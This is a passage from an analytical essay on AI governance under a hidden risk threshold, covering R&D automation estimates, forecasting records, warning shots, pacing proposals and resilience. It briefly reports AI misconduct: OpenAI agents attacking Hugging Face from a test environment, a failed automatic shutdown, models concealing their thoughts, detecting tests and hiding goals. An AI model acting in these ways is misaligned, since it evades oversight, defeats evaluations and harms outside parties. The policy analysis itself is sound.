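- Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.
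- Some tasks may resist automation. If a tenth of the work still takes as long as it does now, and everything else has to wait for it, research can't go more than ten times as fast.
- Training runs can take three months or more, although companies can also improve a model they have already trained.
- Models need data. They can generate their own in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology may depend on slow experiments.

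Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. If full automation does arrive around 2040, there is probably time for ordinary legislation, but a government could hardly ignore a one in five chance of such a disruptive change within about two years.

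For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. The academics may know less about what the companies can do, but they also have less reason to believe in the companies' plans. The sample is small and probably not typical, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

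Even if AI research speeds up, the rest of the world might still change slowly, because new drugs need trials and new materials need supply chains. But defences can be slower than the threats. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

### How far has automation gone?

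In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By August its model Claude was leading about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. "Leading" means the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

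The company built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. A mistake shared by both copies could distort the figure. The index also does not measure speed, because the work that is not automated could still delay the rest.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed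 the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

In the invented example, that range of speeds would give a lead time of 6 to 16 months, so the emergency order could come anywhere from two months late to eight months early. Outsiders can't narrow the range by checking METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Making researchers more productive speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. A researcher at METR (2026) guessed in July that progress would double once staff were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the figure at around five. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain the company had observed, which would be a factor of about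 40 if staff were already four times as productive. People who agreed on how much AI was helping could therefore disagree about how soon progress would double.

### The forecasting record

A forecast can extend the lead time by giving warning before any sign appears, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Members of the public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction in other fields, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

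A government that had planned to act when models reached 50 per cent would have had to act earlier than even Todd expected. A benchmark can also go quickly from giving reassuring results to being too easy to measure further progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce the results in one research benchmark about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and had reached the top of its scale fifteen months later. The law in the invented example would take longer than that.

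Anyone planning a response should allow for the danger arriving sooner than the consensus forecast, though the most dramatic forecast has not always been the best. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the same 18 months, and AI researchers have a long history of promising too much. Test scores are also easier to predict than the point at which a society loses control.

### Would a smaller disaster come first?

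Some people expect a "warning shot", a disaster or near miss serious enough to make governments act but small enough to survive. Weaker AI systems should make mistakes before stronger ones, so the first serious failures might be limited. Ord halved his estimate of the risk this century partly because he expected such a reaction. Events in 2026 give this view some support. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Republicans and Democrats introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems, and OpenAI later paused work on its strongest models.

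Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, doesn't expect researchers to settle the basic disagreements about AI's future and safety until it is too late to change course, and therefore wants a pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent, without claiming precision, and expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. Irving also believes that the newest models increasingly conceal their thoughts, according to a summary of the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026). A system that can do this may make fewer of the small, visible mistakes that would warn people.

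Irving may be right that the disagreements will last, but people might still respond in time. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone loss. A lasting disagreement is also not evidence that the more frightening view is right.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, objects to waiting for "another warning shot". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to ban superintelligence immediately. As the word "another" suggests, people may not recognise a warning when they get one, which weakens the hopeful view. People disagreed, for example, about what the Hugging Face attack meant. A disaster also teaches people most about disasters of the same kind, so a cyberattack may lead to better defences for computer networks without making anyone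 look for hidden goals.

People who fear premature restriction worry that a frightened government might respond to a minor accident by taking permanent emergency powers when repairing the software would have been enough.

The value of a warning shot depends on how long the response takes as well as how often such disasters happen. Suppose persuasive disasters occur at random during the three years before a point of no return. The invented figures below give the chance that at least one comes early enough for the response to be finished in time.

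| Persuasive disasters | Response takes 27 months | Response takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| One a year on average | 53% | 90% |
| One every three years on average | 22% | 54% |
| One a year, but AI progress triples and the three years shrink to one | 0% | 28% |

Even if a persuasive disaster happened every year, the slow response would have only slightly better than even odds of coming in time. The hopeful view therefore depends on governments both finding the disasters convincing and being able to act within months.

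### Slow, fast and concealed thresholds

Warning is most likely to come in time when a threshold approaches slowly and people can measure the trend, as with the loss of professional skill and the spread of chips. By Barnett's lower estimate of algorithmic progress, a training task that needs 100,000 chips today will need one in about ten years, which leaves ample time for a law that takes 27 months. By the higher estimate, that drop will take 2.8 years, so a government that started now would have about seven months to spare. A response to a slow threshold still has to start early if the correction is also slow. A profession that has lost its skills may need years of practice to regain them, much as the phosphorus in the lake's soil took decades to clear.

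Thresholds that are crossed quickly probably leave no time to pass new laws. If AI took over all AI research and r were well above 1, the lead time could shrink to months within a year or two. A thief who copied a dangerous model's weights could publish them within hours. Even an automatic shutdown can fail, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. Only people who already have the authority and equipment to act could respond to such fast threats in time.

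A threshold is concealed if a model hides its goals or a company keeps its strongest systems to itself. Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced research systems for internal use, mainly because releasing them would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. Others expected the need for revenue to force companies to sell them. If the systems do stay hidden, a faster response won't be enough, because outsiders can't start responding until they find out. If a company passed a point of no return in January and outsiders found out in May, even an emergency order that took effect the same day would come four months late.

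## What should be done if the threshold cannot be seen in advance?

When nobody can see a threshold, a government has to decide what to do before it knows how much danger it is in. Economists studied such choices long before they arose in AI. Two papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on developing natural land and one by Claude Henry on irreversible investments, showed that it is worth giving something up to keep an option open if people expect to learn more and can't undo one of their choices. For example, people deciding whether to flood a valley have a reason to wait, because they can still flood it next year but can't restore it afterward.

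### What an open option is worth

Suppose a society can go ahead with a technology now or wait one period to learn whether it is dangerous. Going ahead now brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods, but also a 20 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of 100, so its expected value is 20 − 20, or 0. If the society waits and goes ahead only if the technology is safe, it has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 in the second period, so the expected value of waiting is 8.

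If the society learns nothing by waiting, delay loses its advantage. The society faces the same 20 per cent risk with only one period of gains left, so going ahead after the delay is worth −10. Its best choice is then never to go ahead, which is worth 0, no more than starting immediately. The strongest objection to delay is that a pause gives up benefits for nothing if nobody improves the tests or the safeguards in the meantime.

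In practice, people who wait will probably learn only part of what they need to know. The table's assumptions are that waiting sometimes reveals a real danger but never raises a false alarm, and that the society goes ahead unless it gets a warning.

| Chance that waiting reveals a real danger | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 75% | 3.5 |
| 56% | About 0 |
| 25% | −5.5 |

The society would do better to give the technology up than to trust a test that catches only a quarter of real dangers. This matters for AI because some models can detect when someone is testing them.

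Whether to wait also depends on how likely disaster is. If the chance is 5 per cent, going ahead is worth 15 and waiting for perfect information is worth 9.5. Waiting becomes the better choice when the chance rises above about 11 per cent. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about delay because one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20.

The example also leaves out rivals. If a rival goes ahead anyway and the loss would fall on everyone, a society that waits gives up its first gain of 10 without avoiding the danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American AI companies in this position, where many of their leaders expect to need a slowdown that no company can risk starting alone.

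### Ten players and a hidden threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether groups can cooperate to avoid a threshold they can't see. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put people in groups of ten and gave each player money to keep or to spend on chips for a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players could propose a target and pledge a contribution before contributing, but pledges weren't binding.

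Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it. In the other groups, cooperation collapsed, although players still tended to agree on ambitious targets. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The incentives explain the result. If the threshold is 150 and the pool holds exactly 150 chips, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip reduces the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. With the €0.05 return, the buyer gets €0.20 for €1. The whole group gets €2, so everyone would be better off if everyone contributed, but each player does better by holding back.

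By the same arithmetic, a player has reason to keep contributing only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, so halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would not be enough. In a second study, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow but almost always suffered it when the range was wide.

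AI developers are probably far on the wrong side of that line, since they disagree about whether a threshold exists at all. Research might therefore have to become very good before it does much for cooperation. Developers' task is also harder than the players' in one respect, because a careful developer can't untrain a dangerous model that a careless one has built, whereas a generous player can make up for a stingy one.

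In other respects developers have an easier task. There are few of them and, unlike the players, they deal with each other for years and can ask governments to enforce an agreement. An agreement could also replace the hidden threshold with a visible limit and a penalty for exceeding it. In the game, a fine of more than €0.95 for each missing chip would make it cheaper to contribute than to hold back, wherever the threshold was. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way.

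### Preserving the means of restraint

One response to a hidden threshold is to prepare to stop without deciding to stop. Because so many of his pathways are hard to reverse, Barnett wants governments to protect their ability to restrain AI now, at what he considers a small cost. He makes five proposals:

- Governments should find existing stocks of AI chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work.
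- They should keep chip production in few hands, partly by limiting exports of the machines that make chips.
- They should pay for monitoring technology that can distinguish training from the ordinary use of a model, and that can withstand attacks by a state.
- They should require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips. They might also station permanent inspectors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power stations.
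- The United States and China should begin to exchange information, such as the locations of their large data centres.

The best argument for these measures is that they are useful for more than halting AI development. Barnett points out that a government needs much the same equipment to slow development or steer it towards safer methods as to stop it. If the danger turns out to be small, the government has wasted only the money it spent on some inspectors and some research. In the two-period example, a society that needed such equipment in order to wait would gain by giving anything up to 8 for it.

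The drawbacks are larger than that comparison suggests. To keep chips easy to find, Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would strengthen a few firms that already own most of the world's AI chips. Keeping the supply chain concentrated would protect manufacturers that face very little competition. Export limits also make diplomacy harder, because a country that can't buy the machines has a reason to build its own and less reason to trust the countries that refused to sell.

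Halting AI development would require far greater sacrifices than keeping the option to halt. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty underlies Barnett's regime, accept that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They consider all this better than a race to superintelligence. They would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of what the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 probably took, and allow no more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent together outside monitored sites. The limits are so low partly because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so they have to leave a wide safety margin, which rules out some training that would have been safe.

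### Setting triggers in advance

Governments and companies could agree now on conditions that would trigger a slowdown in AI development. Such an agreement has little downside if the conditions are never met. If they are met, people can respond faster because they have already debated what to do. Company safety frameworks already contain such conditions, but the company usually chooses them, decides whether they have been met, and can rewrite the framework.

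It is hard to know where to set a trigger for stopping development when the threshold is hidden. Suppose the danger begins at a capability level between 100 and 200, with every level equally likely. A trigger at 150, the best guess, comes too late half the time. A trigger at 110 comes too late only a tenth of the time, but on average it stops development 40 points before the danger begins.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. The letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, requests an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing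 automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

The signatories did not ask for a slowdown at the time or say what should trigger one. This made it easier for people with different views of the danger to sign, but it left open the hardest question, which is when to slow down. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording played down the danger, and that better security and oversight would be no use against a self-improving superintelligence. One signatory from OpenAI had the opposite worry and promised to fight any attempt to turn a slowdown into a permanent pause.

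Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and has since gone further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He followed it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for companies at the frontier. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the plan, it has five parts:

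- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
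- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
- Further rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The waiting period is the part closest to an automatic trigger, because the arrival of a much stronger model would start it. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei has said the period may lengthen. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment similarly supported a high target and then gave less.

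In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 is not enough when the driver has no idea where the edge is, and Häggström likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous system. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. In the previous section's invented example, an emergency order took 8 months to put into effect and a law took 27, so the longer waits could leave enough time for an order but not for a law.

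Pausing AI development is the right advice if the threshold might become visible with time or if developers can use the pause to look for it. Slowing down can also be enough if the threshold becomes easier to see as development continues. What people do with the time therefore matters as much as how long they wait. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that this helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That is a real gain, but it doesn't show whether the delay also made the next model easier to align. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

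A legal trigger has to define an unacceptable risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential Anthropic draft obtained by Politico would have the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Numbers like these protect companies from arbitrary decisions. But the government would have to forecast the damage, and a test of direct damage could miss a model that causes no harm itself but helps to build one that does.

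It is uncertain whether any such law will pass. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### Building resilience

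Other people would rather make society better at absorbing harm than restrict the technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. They also argue that nobody has a sound basis for calculating the probability of catastrophe. Someone who agrees can't use the two-period example, because it starts from such a probability.

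Because of that uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer measures that help in many possible futures and do little harm if a forecast proves wrong. For instance, they would counter fraudulent emails written with AI by improving email filters and browsers instead of trying to build a model that can't write a persuasive message. Other measures include protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of incidents, helping defenders to use AI and strengthening institutions such as the free press. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because a failure in one of those organisations could affect everyone.

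At its best, building resilience doesn't require anyone to find the threshold, because better defences are worth having wherever it lies. It also keeps the benefits of AI and gives nobody new powers over research. In the tipping equation, resilience increases the size of the shock needed to push society into a different state.

The weakness of this approach is that it works only if people can recover from the harm. A hospital with paper records can survive a cyberattack, but general preparation would not help people who had permanently lost control of their institutions. The slow spread of AI through the economy also does not protect against accidents inside the companies that build it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before any customer had adopted them for that purpose. The attack did limited damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, but it reached another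 company without going through the slow stages their argument depends on.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects more to the people making the forecasts than to the forecasts themselves. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In September he had said that companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

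Amodei answers that one company's refusal could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well. This is a good reply to Sacks's point in September, but it doesn't rebut the charge of regulatory capture, since a rule can be necessary and still favour the firms that wrote it. People who want regulation also worry about capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called for regulation but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

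The plan's details are mixed evidence of self-interest. A leading company gains if everyone has to keep to the present pace, and licensed testing takes a larger share of a newcomer's income than of a giant's. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and as refusing to let compliance protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both.

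Despite their disagreement, Barnett, Amodei, and Narayanan and Kapoor all want governments to know more about what happens inside AI companies, and all support incident reporting. Such reporting doesn't slow development, and it makes any later delay more valuable by raising the chance that people will learn something from the delay.

### When the restriction can't be undone

A restriction adopted to keep options open can also remove some, because it may stay in force even after the technology proves safe. Suppose the chance of disaster in the two-period example is 15 per cent. Going ahead is then worth 5, and waiting for perfect information is worth 8.5. But if the chance that the restriction will stay in force after the technology proves safe is more than about 41 per cent, waiting is worth less than going ahead. The more benefits a society expects from AI, the more it would lose from a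 permanent mistake.

Emergency powers often outlast the reasons for them, even when an expiry date forces politicians to reconsider them. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave investigators wider access to business records under a provision that was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing the provision until it lapsed in March 2020. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year since.

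A halt on AI would create powers of this kind on a larger scale. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the limits, so they would have the main say in when to lift them. Both governments might prefer to keep a system that tracks the location and use of every large group of chips. If they also used AI to run the enforcement, they would come closer to the lock-in that Forethought describes.

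Private monopolies could last just as long. Companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to limit what they produce, which competition law normally forbids. An opinion piece, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), attacks the idea of suspending that law so that companies can "form a cartel". Private talks among the leading companies would increase this danger, even if all the participants were sincere, while a public body that set the pace and published its reasons would reduce it.

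Restrictions don't always last, however. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, then restored access (Fortune, 2026). That restriction covered particular models and had a condition for ending it. A ban on a whole field of research would be harder to lift, because researchers would leave for other work and nobody could easily show that the field had become safe.

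Governments can make a restriction easier to reverse by deciding beforehand what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Courts could also hear appeals, and a legislature could make the restriction expire unless it votes to extend it. But if a limit on training expires every year, developers can prepare to resume on the day it lapses, and rivals have less reason to believe that it will hold. An expiry date therefore suits a power to order a brief halt better than it suits a treaty, which countries will join only if they expect it to last. A treaty instead needs a way to raise its limits as safety research improves.
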